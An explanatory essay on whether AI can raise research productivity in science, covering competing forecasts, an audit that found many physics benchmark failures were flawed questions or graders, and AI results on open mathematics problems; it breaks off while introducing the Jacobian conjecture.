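# Can AI Raise Research Productivity in the Sciences? How to Weigh Its Failures and Successes

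## What is the disagreement about?

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, analyse data and, increasingly, to attack research problems directly. Well-informed people disagree widely about whether this will make science as a whole advance faster. In 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used AI to solve one of the Millennium problems, a set of mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But physicists who work with similar systems report that a person still has to check the output line by line. One of them, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, supervised an AI through a whole paper as he would a student. Matt von Hippel, a particle theorist turned journalist, discusses both developments on his blog, 4gravitons, in *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*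 and the posts around it. In these posts, some mathematicians wonder what will be left for them to do. Von Hippel thinks physicists still need to be as careful about details as before, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the AI's answer is correct.

### What research productivity is

Research productivity is the amount of useful new knowledge that a unit of research effort yields, where effort means people's time and the money that goes into equipment and computing. It is hard to measure, so people often argue about something else under the same name. Four quantities need separating:

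- speed on a task: how long it takes to finish one defined piece of work, such as a calculation or a literature search;
- papers per scientist;
- discoveries per scientist, which comes closest to research productivity;
- the rate of progress of a field, which also depends on how many scientists work in it and on whether they notice and use each other's discoveries.

A large gain in speed on a task can leave a field's overall progress almost unchanged. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, describes the result as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", a line that Blekhman quotes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. He multiplies roughly two hundred million proteins by five years of a doctoral student's work each. That is a fair description of speed on the task,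 but biology did not advance by a billion years, because nobody would have spent a doctorate on most of those proteins, and a protein's shape is one step on the way to a drug or an explanation.

Economists have a particular reason to care about research productivity: many of them think it has been falling for decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple product:

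rate of progress = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. The pace of doubling held steady, but by the end of the period it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the left side of the equation stayed level, research productivity must have dropped to about one eighteenth of what it was. Over forty-odd years, it fell by 6 or 7 percent a year, halving about once a decade.

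A field in this position has to keep hiring just to maintain its pace, and it will eventually run out of people or money, which is why reversing the decline in productivity would matter so much. If AI made every chip researcher ten times as productive, it would undo a little over three decades of decline. But if ideas kept getting harder to find at the same rate, that gain would be lost over the next three decades unless AI kept improving.

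Not every economist accepts the diagnosis. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research spending had risen, while firms' growth, after accounting for patenting, had weakened. On this reading, companies have as many ideas as ever but get less growth from them. But patent counts have the same weakness as paper counts, since a firm can file more patents without knowing more. The result still weakens the inference from slow economic growth to scarce ideas, though it has less bearing on the chip example, where Bloom and colleagues measured progress by a physical quantity.

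### Models, benchmarks and scores

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models, programs that have learned from a vast amount of text which words are likely to follow which. Developers then train them further so that they almost always respond as a helpful assistant would. Recent models also write out long intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. An agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps using tools such as code and web search. For example, it can run a calculation, check the result and try again.

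In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. DeepMind trained its Go-playing program AlphaGo this way, and developers now use the same method to train language models on mathematics and code. It works best on tasks where a computer can do the scoring.

That condition holds for closed-ended problems, which have one definite answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. Most benchmarks consist of closed-ended problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An open problem is a question that nobody yet knows the answer to.

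Because a language model's output varies from one run to the next, testers often let it try each problem several times. With four attempts, mean@4 is the average share of correct answers, and pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. A model gets two of them right every time, four of them right once in four tries, and the other four never. Its mean@4 is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / 10, or 30 percent, and its pass@4 is 60 percent. (If it had the same 30 percent chance on every problem and every attempt, pass@4 would come out near 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. Models usually fall short of that figure because they fail on the same problems again and again.)

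Which of the two scores matters depends on how much time an expert needs to establish whether an output is correct. When a computer can check a proof in minutes, one success in four attempts is nearly as good as four. A physicist who has to spend a week checking each answer will care much more about mean@4.

### The case for a fast rise

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the boldest forecast that comes with a worked-out argument. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

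Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help when other things are in short supply. He thinks it would help biology a lot, because the field is short of thought. If biology were mainly short of experiments and data, extra intelligence would help little, just as more pilots do little for an air force without enough planes. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The successful projects were often small and unfashionable. Most of the discoveries also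 do not depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them in parallel. From this evidence, he estimates that AI could make progress ten times faster. He is open to a much larger speed-up, even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells take time to grow and experiments need several rounds however clever the experimenter is.

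These figures are guesses, as Amodei acknowledges. The CRISPR example is harder to explain away than the argument from repeat discoverers, which looks like the weakest part. Early success also brings a scientist money, equipment and good students, and any of those could explain a second success.

Hassabis expects a large gain too, but from a more modest kind of AI. In the published conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that for the next decade or so people will still supply the hypotheses, while AI tools make them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. He looks for problems with an enormous number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding met all these conditions. An average protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and structural biologists had already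 worked out some 150,000 real structures by experiment. He says today's systems cannot come up with a deep conjecture, which he considers much harder than solving one.

To show that such tools spread, Manyika and Hassabis (2026) report in *AI is transforming science* that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's database. They see access to tools as the main obstacle for other researchers. The number of users shows that scientists find the database useful, but not how many discoveries they made with it. In Hassabis's forecast, "more efficient" could refer to any of the first three quantities on the list above. Hassabis and Amodei both lead companies that sell AI, which is a reason to look closely at their numbers but doesn't answer their arguments.

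### The case for doubt

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor enjoy using AI in their own research every day, but they worry about science as an institution. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, they point out that the yearly output of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on any measure they could find, stayed level or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. One measure is the share of Nobel-winning discoveries that were less than 20 years old, which fell from about 90 percent in 1970 to half by 2015. They concede that all such measures have flaws; AlphaFold, for example, scores low on a popular index of how "disruptive" a paper is.

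Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that a scientist can read only so many papers a year. As the number of papers grows, readers fall back on work that is already famous, and an unfamiliar idea has less chance of catching on. Scientists know this, and universities judge them by how much they publish, so they pick safe topics. AI makes papers easier to produce and so adds to the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the push for more AI to adding lanes to a highway when the hold-up is at the toll booth. They also worry about misused machine learning, which had put errors into more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before the current language models. Another worry is that a model that predicts well can keep a wrong theory alive, much as adding circles within circles kept the Earth-centred picture of the planets accurate for centuries.

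When a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that it answers the wrong claim, because it deals with the language models of mid-2025 while Amodei and others are forecasting far more capable AI. The objection is effective against the passages on faulty code and statistics, since a better model would make fewer mistakes and catch more of other people's. It is much less effective against the argument from attention, because a better model that writes more papers leaves researchers with more to read unless machines also take over the reading.

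Messeri and Crockett (2024), an anthropologist and a psychologist, mean their argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* to apply to future systems as well. They argue that scientists who trust AI as a colleague may believe they understand a phenomenon when they only have a tool that can predict it. These scientists may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those they can test with the tool. If a whole field does this, it becomes a "monoculture", with one style of question and few people placed to notice its errors, and it will "produce more but understand less". A more capable model does not remove the danger, and may increase it by being easier to trust. Messeri and Crockett support this with experiments in which people trusted AI more on tasks that looked objective, analytical and laborious,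 as research does. They have no measurements showing that this has already happened in any field, so their paper is best read as a warning about how it could happen.

### Two separate questions

People who argue about AI in science are often also arguing about scientists. Von Hippel noticed this in 2026 when he read a thread by an anonymous string-theory enthusiast who thought AI good only at routine calculation, and was pleased, because he thought most physicists did nothing else. Von Hippel drew up a chart with the ability of AI on one axis and "misanthropy about science" on the other. In paraphrase:

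| View of AI | Academia is mostly fine | Most scientists waste time and money |
|---|---|---|
| AI geniuses are coming | Research becomes something like chess, which people play for fun while they try to follow the machines' insights | The public sees that AI does the job better, scientists lose their posts, and real breakthroughs begin |
| AI can do routine work | Scientists get more time for creative work, though the training of juniors needs thought | AI does what mediocre scientists do; if they leave, the original ones inherit the field |
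| AI is hype | Most scientists ignore it, and the danger is that it misleads students and the public | Scientists advertise for AI companies, as one would expect of people who play for reputation |

Hassabis belongs in the middle row on the left, at least for the coming decade. Amodei belongs in the top row, leaning slightly right because he blames the scientific community for neglecting promising work. Narayanan and Kapoor don't clearly fit in any cell. They think AI is useful and science is in poor shape, but they blame incentives, while those in the right-hand column blame people. They also expect more AI to make matters worse. Von Hippel himself says the chart leaves out cost, and people may not be willing to pay for everything AI can do in principle.

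### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about empirical questions. One is where the bottleneck lies, meaning the stage of research that limits overall progress because AI does not speed it up. Amodei says good ideas are scarce and that most of the big ones can be pursued in parallel. Narayanan and Kapoor say that ideas and papers are plentiful and that the scientific community is bad at picking out the ones that matter. If Amodei is right, the fields that use AI most should soon produce more discoveries that other scientists build on, not just more papers.

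The two sides also make different assumptions about how easily AI's work can be checked. An optimist can accept a high failure rate if checking is easy, as it is for a proof that a computer can verify. Anthropic recently spent about $1,000 on AI to complete a long calculation in von Hippel's old field, and he noted that the problem happened to be particularly easy to verify. Nobody knows how many scientific problems are as easy to verify.

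The disagreement also extends to the choice of research questions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of six fields in which papers that used AI were more likely to solve known problems than to raise new ones. Hassabis would expect this of current systems. Von Hippel suspects the cause is that scientists rarely write down how they came up with an idea, so a model trained on their papers has little to learn from. If so, the gap could narrow as records of people working with AI accumulate, but it could last if the cause is more fundamental.

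No amount of data will settle all of the disagreement, because people differ on what counts as a discovery. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted this, arguing that "useful" and even "novel" are fuzzy words. The prediction no longer holds in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong and everyone agreed that the Millennium problems were important long before an AI solved one. Physics and biology have fewer problems like these, so the prediction may hold there for some time.

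## What do low scores on hard science benchmarks show?

In the autumn of 2025, the leading models got most of the questions wrong on two physics benchmarks written by working physicists, and people who doubted AI's ability in science could cite those results. A year later, a team led from Yale checked those two benchmarks and four others by hand and concluded that few of the answers marked wrong were the models' mistakes. Usually the question was flawed, the answer key was wrong, or the marking software had rejected a correct answer. After corrections, the best model scored between 79 and 95 percent on all six.

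### How physicists build such a benchmark

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presented 71 problems written by more than 50 physicists at some 30 institutions. The paper compares their difficulty to that of a warm-up exercise a supervisor might give a new doctoral student. Each problem took an average of more than 40 hours of expert work to prepare and usually went through at least three rounds of revision.

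Each problem needed an answer that nobody could find by searching the web, that a model was unlikely to guess, and that a computer could mark. Physics answers are often simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, so the physicists chose quantities with more complicated values. In the one problem they published with its solution, five operations in a small quantum computer each fail with probability p, and the solver must calculate the accuracy of the final state. The answer is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p, with coefficients such as 2048/3375.

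The model first writes out its solution freely and then copies the final answer into a template. A program compares this with the answer key. It accepts numbers within a tolerance, uses algebra software to test whether two formulas are equal, and runs test cases on answers written as code. If an answer has several parts, all of them must match. The key to the other 70 problems is secret. Outsiders send a full batch of answers to a server, which returns a single overall score. This keeps the key out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing which of their answers the program rejected.

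GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, averaged 5.7 percent on the full problems over five attempts, and 12.6 percent when it could run code and search the web. It scored 15.3 percent on the smaller steps into which the physicists had divided each problem, and 21.4 percent with both tools. No other model got above 2 percent on the full problems. Zhu and colleagues concluded that models were far from solving such problems reliably, and thought that new generations of models might continue to do poorly on the benchmark for a long time. Some of the physicists found that checking a plausible answer could take longer than solving the problem themselves. The Decoder reported that the researchers thought an assistant for single steps was a more realistic goal for the foreseeable future than an "AI scientist".

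The second benchmark, *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), covers condensed matter theory, which deals with how large numbers of interacting particles produce magnetism, superconductivity and other collective behaviour. It contains 50 problems that the people who wrote them would expect a strong graduate student to answer. The marking program gave no partial credit. GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models tested, with 30 percent. The average was 11.4 percent, and 18 of the problems were not solved by any model. Pan and colleagues concluded that "current LLMs [large language models] cannot function as research assistants".

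Contributors could test a draft problem on four models in a shared spreadsheet and make it harder. Once all four had failed it, a second author checked it. This process can raise the share of faulty problems, because models also fail any problem whose answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors draft 100 problems, 10 of them with a wrong key, and the models solve 70 of the 90 sound ones. If the contributors keep only the problems the models fail, 30 remain, and a third of those are faulty. The second author has to catch nearly all of these, though few people in the world can solve such problems.

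### The Yale audit

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., September 2026) examined whether the low scores accurately reflected the models' ability. Physicists who used the models in their work thought they were much better than the benchmarks suggested. The study used six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics consist of exercises and exam-style questions, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark and HLE-Physics, which is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions across academic subjects.

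The auditors sorted the failures into three kinds:

- a model error, where the question and the key are sound and the model's answer is wrong;
- a grader error, where the question, the key and the model's answer are all sound, but the marking procedure rejects the answer;
- a benchmark error, where the question or its key is at fault, for example because the question leaves out an assumption that the solver needs.

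OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered the questions in HLE-Physics and the three exercise-based sets, with up to five attempts per question in some sets and one in others. Physics doctoral students then reviewed the 250 questions on which the marking procedure had rejected every attempt, and the team deleted any that were flawed.

The auditors checked CritPt and CMT-Benchmark more thoroughly. They sought a specialist to review each problem, whether or not the model had got it right, but found specialists for only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems. They asked each specialist to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. The CritPt specialists had no access to the secret answer key, so they worked out their own solutions. Where possible, specialists repaired flawed problems by correcting the key or adding the missing assumption. The auditors then ran the models again and used a language model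 to compare the new answers with the references.

The table shows mean@4 in percent, before and after the corrections, for GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The earlier CritPt scores are averages over five attempts and come from *CritPt Benchmark*, a leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Corrected pass@4, GPT-5.6 Sol |
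|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 | 94.4 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 98.0 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 | 91.4 |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 | 95.4 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 | 96.0 |
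| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 | 93.9 |

Across the six audits, the reviewers counted 308 errors, only 19 of which were the model's. They could not count grader errors for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark because they had no record of how the original graders had marked each answer.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
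| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

### A missing convention and a rejected formula

One of the repaired CritPt problems concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet. Each spin on the honeycomb lattice interacts with three neighbours, and the direction of the bond between two spins determines whether their x, y or z components interact. The problem sets all three interaction strengths to 1 on a small lattice. The solver has to find the lowest energy to three decimal places, how many states share it, and how many of those states belong to a class called flux-free.

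Physicists describe a spin either with a Pauli matrix σ, whose values are +1 and −1, or with a spin operator S = σ/2, whose values are +1/2 and −1/2. For two neighbouring spins i and j,

SᵢSⱼ = (σᵢ/2)(σⱼ/2) = σᵢσⱼ/4

so with the same interaction strength, the second convention gives an energy four times smaller. Both conventions are common, and the original problem left open which one to use. The choice doesn't affect the number of states. But since CritPt's program accepts an answer only if every part matches, a solver who picked the other convention would score zero after doing all the physics correctly. The specialist repaired the problem by writing out the energy formula in Pauli matrices, which leaves the calculation as hard as it was.

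The example of a grader error comes from PHYBench. Three identical balls of weight P touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. What is the tension T in the rope? The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball presses on each lower ball with a force P/√6. The horizontal part of that force is P/(3√2). It pushes the lower ball outwards, and the rope holds it in with a force of √3 × T. Setting the two equal gives

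T = P/(3√6)

GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The answer key has T = √6P/18, which is equivalent: multiplying the top and bottom of GPT-5.6 Sol's fraction by √6 gives the key's formula, and both are about 0.136P. PHYBench's grader measures how much editing would turn one formula into the other, and it gave the answer 0 points. Graders like this one, which follow fixed rules, caused 88 of the 95 known grader errors, all on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

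Some of the mistakes in the answer keys are elementary. One HLE-Physics question, about the angles between stars as two observers see them, asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Such quantities are never negative, so their ratio can't be either, but the key gives −√2. GPT-5.6 Sol found the correct value, 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question offers three possible times for an electron's flight but no information from which to calculate one. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the time could not be determined, and the grader marked the reply wrong.

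### How far to trust the corrected scores

A score can rise after an audit because the model gets credit for more answers or because the auditors delete questions that it failed. The rise on PHYBench comes mostly from the first effect, since GPT-5.6 Sol got credit for about 27 questions before the audit and about 79 after it. On HLE-Physics the number of credited answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The whole rise from 47.3 to 78.7 percent therefore comes from deleting 86 questions, and it is valid only if the reviewers were right that those questions were flawed. Ansari and colleagues reply that they did not simply remove the questions the model couldn't do, because in many cases it had solved the problem correctly and the answer key was wrong. CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison, because the team kept 49 of the 50 problems and used the same grader before and after.

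On the four sets where reviewers saw only rejected answers, they could not find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. Flawed questions also stayed in if GPT-5.6 Sol's answer happened to match the key. This gives that model a small advantage over the other two, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best at physics.

Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 rejected questions and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those cases, they agreed that the model was not at fault and differed only on whether the benchmark or the grader was. A third reviewer decided the other 22, where they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. Even if it was at fault in all 22, model errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 questions, or 14 percent. A bigger worry than these disagreements is that both reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have swayed them the same way.

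The figure of 19 model errors in 308 would also be too low as an error rate. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol still fails about one attempt in five on the questions that remain. The reviewers never saw most of these failures, because another attempt at the same question had succeeded. And when a question was flawed, they recorded a benchmark error even if the model's answer was also wrong.

### What went wrong in marking CritPt

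CritPt had the largest gap of the three expert-written sets, and flawed questions explain little of it. Before the specialists repaired any problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 percent on the 56 problems under the Yale team's procedure, compared with 32.3 percent on the leaderboard. The repairs added about five points. The specialists found flaws in 21 of the 56 problems, so the model must often have guessed the intended meaning.

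That leaves 50 points to explain. Leaving out the 14 problems without a specialist can explain only a little of this, because even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all of them on the leaderboard, its score on the other 56 would have been only 40 percent. Tools may explain some of the rest. Artificial Analysis ran the models without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools over many steps, while the Yale team gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the Yale tests, and its score still rose from 17.7 to 54.6 percent. Leaving out problems could have lifted it to 23 percent at most, so most of Gemini's gain came from new reference answers, a different marking procedure and the repairs. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain probably did too.

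CritPt's server seems to have been rejecting many correct answers. The secret answer key may contain mistakes, or the program may fail to recognise equivalent answers, as happened on PHYBench. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the server returns only a total score. The main reason for caution is that a single specialist wrote each new reference solution and could use AI tools, so a specialist who relied on AI might have repeated the model's mistake. However, Ansari and colleagues required their specialists to verify the results independently, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 gives their finding some outside support. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and the model averaged 88.4 percent on the corrected set. Anthropic has an interest in high scores, but it used a different set of corrections and a different judge.

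Zhu and colleagues were probably right that the models of 2025 could not reliably solve problems like those in CritPt. The Yale team did not test GPT-5 again, but they did test Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model. Like GPT-5 a year earlier, it scored about 5 percent on the original CritPt and just under 30 percent on the original CMT-Benchmark. On the corrected versions it scored 28 and 55 percent. If GPT-5 would have gained as much, it was far better at physics than its scores suggested, but still failed most of CritPt. Zhu and colleagues' guess that the benchmark would stay difficult for long now looks less accurate. On CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 48 of the 49 remaining problems at least once in four attempts, so it must have solved at least 16 of the 18 that no model solved in 2025.

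### The mistakes that remain

Ansari and colleagues examined the 45 questions, out of 462 in the corrected sets, on which GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than two of its four answers accepted. In some cases, the model failed to answer the question as written. One problem required the sum of three symmetry factors. The model correctly found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals instead. In a problem about light passing through two slits, it used the wavelength that the question excluded.

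In other cases the model overlooked a possibility that the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question covers a range of conditions that includes the extreme case in which electrons cannot move from site to site, so the material cannot superconduct. In all four attempts, the model still accepted the claim that the system was superconducting. In a CritPt problem about forces between illuminated particles, the model left out the complex phase of certain parameters, though that phase can reverse the sign of the predicted force.

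The model also applied sound results where they do not hold. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path. The model used this rule to work out where the fragments would land, but fragments can land at different times, and the rule only relates their positions at the same moment. In another problem, the model took a minus sign from a published paper that had calculated a related quantity, and it did so in three of its four attempts. Such mistakes are especially awkward in research, because people constantly borrow results from earlier papers, and a reader who checks the source will find the formula there.

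### Other audits and newer tests

Benchmarks in other fields also contain errors. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that around 30 percent of the answers could be wrong. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the benchmark's own team partly replicated the finding. The Yale figure for physics is higher, at 86 of 202 questions, or 43 percent, but the reviewers examined only questions that the model had failed. Ansari and colleagues also cite SciCode-Verified, an expert correction of a scientific programming benchmark that raised scores substantially. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, corrected 135 of the 350 problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June 2026 and removed another 12.

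Flaws like these put a ceiling on the score. A model that answered every sound question in HLE-Physics correctly and missed every flawed one would have scored 57 percent, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 47 percent was closer to the maximum than it looked. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page calls this the "noise ceiling", and in September 2026 it announced a cleaned-up version of the test with some harder questions. CritPt may have a ceiling too. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the original version with 35.7 percent, only three points above GPT-5.6 Sol. CritPt also has a revised version, and Artificial Analysis now uses the 40 hardest problems from it in its overall index of model ability, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

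A newer test, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on the argument that leads to the answer. It takes problems from physics papers and splits each into several parts. In 63 problems, the model has to derive a published result from given premises. The other 43 change a condition in the paper, and the model has to work out what follows and which of the paper's arguments still hold. A correct formula without the derivation does not earn the mark.

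GPT-5.6 Sol got 88 percent of the parts right on the published results but completed only 68 percent of the problems. Most of these problems have four parts, so it would have completed about 61 percent if its mistakes were spread randomly across the parts. On the altered problems, it completed 74 percent without tools and 79 percent with them. Across the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, tools cut calculation errors on these problems from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. Of the 31 parts that GPT-5.6 Sol missed on the published results, 20 had incomplete or unsupported answers, for instance because it stated a result without deriving it.

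These scores suggest real limits more convincingly than CritPt's did, because the errors have a recognisable pattern and much of the work is nearly complete. But PHYRD could have faults too. All five models failed six of the 63 problems, and after the Yale audit it would be worth having an outside expert check those first. On FrontierScience, a benchmark from OpenAI, a fairly small Qwen model scored 61 percent, and 72 percent after Zhang and colleagues trained it on derivations from their own system. If a model of that size does so well, FrontierScience probably won't distinguish the leading models for much longer.

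### What a perfect score would leave out

Someone makes a benchmark problem precise before the model attempts it. In the Kitaev problem, the specialist supplied the missing convention. A physicist doing research has to notice that two papers disagree by a factor of four because they define a spin differently. Correcting the benchmark makes the score fairer, but the test then no longer measures whether the model can notice such a difference itself.

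Benchmark problems also have answers that someone already knows or can work out in a few days. At 87.5 percent accuracy, one answer in eight is wrong, and a researcher without an answer key doesn't know which. If a project needed ten such steps in a row, with mistakes falling at random and nobody checking for them, all ten would be right only about a quarter of the time.

These tests also leave out most of the work before and after a calculation. CritPt includes problems from experimental physics, but the model has no equipment, so it can only design or interpret experiments. None of the six benchmarks measures whether a model can find a question worth asking. The Yale team also tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and had not fully solved any by the time it published.

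## What do AI's solutions to open problems show?

AI did far better on open problems in mathematics in 2026 than the Yale team's agents did in physics. At the start of the year, the successes were small. On 4gravitons, von Hippel describes a study in which researchers ran an AI on a collection of minor questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI resolved a few of them, in some cases by finding a published solution that nobody had linked to the collection. By the end of November, AI had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures and helped solve two Millennium problems.

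### The record in mathematics

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a triangular grid gives nearly 3n. Erdős found that the count for a suitably scaled square grid eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n, but grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any small positive number ε, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model proved that some arrangements exceed this bound. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

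The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that the speed can become infinite. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), a post on 4gravitons, von Hippel says the proof cost $15 million.

The Riemann hypothesis states that the points where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero all lie on a single straight line, apart from a well-understood family. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's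 hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. That was fair, since one zero off the line would refute the hypothesis however many lie on it. A proof of the hypothesis followed in November, again with AI.

Famous successes don't give a success rate, because a company can try many problems and announce only the ones it solved. OpenAI's October release is more informative. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. So it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them, and the share it solved completely must be smaller.

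OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is a tiny fraction, but one day is little time to check the others. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, noted in November that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. A person has to read the arguments in the rest to check them.

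*OpenProblemBench* (2026) gives a similar rate for a different set of problems. It contains 82 unresolved problems from the mathematics and theoretical physics literature, each with the context and earlier progress that a newcomer would need. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14 percent judged solved, or about 11 problems. The full-size open models scored 5.5 to 6.7 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 9 percent, because the compilers chose problems whose proposed solutions are comparatively easy to check, and a judged solution is weaker evidence than a computer-checked proof. But both sets suggest that an AI in late 2026 could make headway on roughly one open problem in ten, which is a remarkable rate for problems that nobody had solved.

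In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Because the ranking depends on what mathematicians write about, AI companies could not fill the list with problems that suited their models. But the count includes every problem on the list resolved in those months, with or without AI, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

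### How to check a counterexample

Some of these results are very easy to check, and the Jacobian conjecture is a good example. It concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only polynomials. One such map is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes area (or volume, with three variables) near each point. For this map it equals 1 everywhere. The map also has a polynomial inverse, meaning a polynomial map that undoes it. The inverse takes the output (u, v) back to the input (u − v², v). The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

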